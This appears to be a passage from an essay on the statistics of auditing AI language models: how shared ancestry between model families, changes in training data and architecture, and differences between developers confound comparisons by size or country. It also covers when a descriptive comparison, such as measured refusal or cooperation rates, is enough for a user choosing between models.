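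Newer and larger models gave more rational answers to the questions about beliefs. Gemini 1.5 Pro gave mostly rational answers to all ten, the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash to five and the older Gemini 1.0 Pro to two. On the questions about preferences, newer and larger models tended to give more of the irrational answers that people give. Claude 3 Opus gave mostly human-like answers to four of the six questions, Claude 3 Haiku to three and Claude 2 to one.

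Bini and colleagues included *fixed effects* for the families, so they compared each model only with others in its family. This removes the influence of anything that stays the same within a family, but not of what changes from one model to the next. They report that Llama 3 had more than eight times as much training data as Llama 2, and that the other three families also changed their architecture between generations. Comparisons of size have similar problems. Gemini 1.5 Flash was trained on Gemini 1.5 Pro's outputs, and only the two Llama 3 models had similar architectures and data. GPT-4o, which the study treats as the smaller version of GPT-4, also came out a year after it.

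There are also only four model families. If size had no effect, all four would still change in the same direction by chance one time in eight, and collecting 100 answers per question doesn't change those odds. Bini and colleagues present their own explanations, such as greater use of human feedback in training, as conjectures.

### Statistical models with lineage terms

An auditor with many models and no control over their training can at least account for ancestry in the analysis. The mixed model for a yes-or-no behaviour might become

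log(p / (1 − p)) = country effect + developer effect + model effect + prompt effect + interaction

where the interaction is between model and prompt. The developer term lets models from the same company resemble one another, so the program no longer treats each as separate evidence about its country. If the auditor used fixed effects for developers, it would be impossible to estimate the country effect at all, because no developer in the data changes country. The alternative is to treat developers as a sample from a larger population and judge the country effect against the spread among them. With five or six developers, the interval will usually be very wide, and that is an accurate picture of the evidence.

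Linguists use similar models because related languages aren't independent either. *Computational Typology* (2025) explains that a single term per family captures only part of the dependence, since some members of a family are much more closely related than others. A *phylogenetic* model uses the whole family tree, so it treats two languages that split recently as more alike than two distantly related ones.

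An auditor could correct for shared ancestry using a tree from PhyloLM or LLM DNA. But a tree gives each model one line of descent, while a real model may have weights from one developer and training data generated by another developer's model. Even a perfect tree would correct only for ancestry. If Chinese and American developers also differed in size, budget or release dates, the estimated country effect would still include those differences.

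### When a description is enough

Auditors can reply that many users don't need to know the cause. A hospital choosing between models A and B wants the one that corrects more dosage errors, whether that advantage comes from the model's data or its post-training. This reply seems right for a choice among existing models under conditions like those of the test, where a well-measured difference is enough.

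A description of how models behave can also be more useful than a theory about where their differences come from. A government agency worried about political censorship could exclude all Chinese models, or it could test each candidate. Pan and Xu found refusal rates from 10% to 60% among Chinese models, so country of origin is a rough guide to how often a particular model will refuse. A ban on Chinese developers would also miss a model that a company in another country had distilled from DeepSeek's R1, but testing would catch it if it still refused the questions.

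The reply is weaker when somebody uses the audit to predict how a model outside it will behave. A company that chose GPT-4o Mini for its cooperativeness and then upgraded to GPT-5 Mini would have seen the cooperation rate fall from 50.3% to 6.3% in Affonso's games. (The paper reports that the newer model defects 33 times as often, but by its own figures the defection rate rose from about 50% to 94%.) The company could avoid this mistake without knowing the cause by testing the new version before switching.

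A regulator deciding whether to require or forbid a training method needs to know what caused a difference between models, and so does a developer trying to fix a problem. If model A goes along with mistakes because of its pretraining data, replacing its instruction data may achieve little, and the developer could not learn that in advance from any ranking of finished models.
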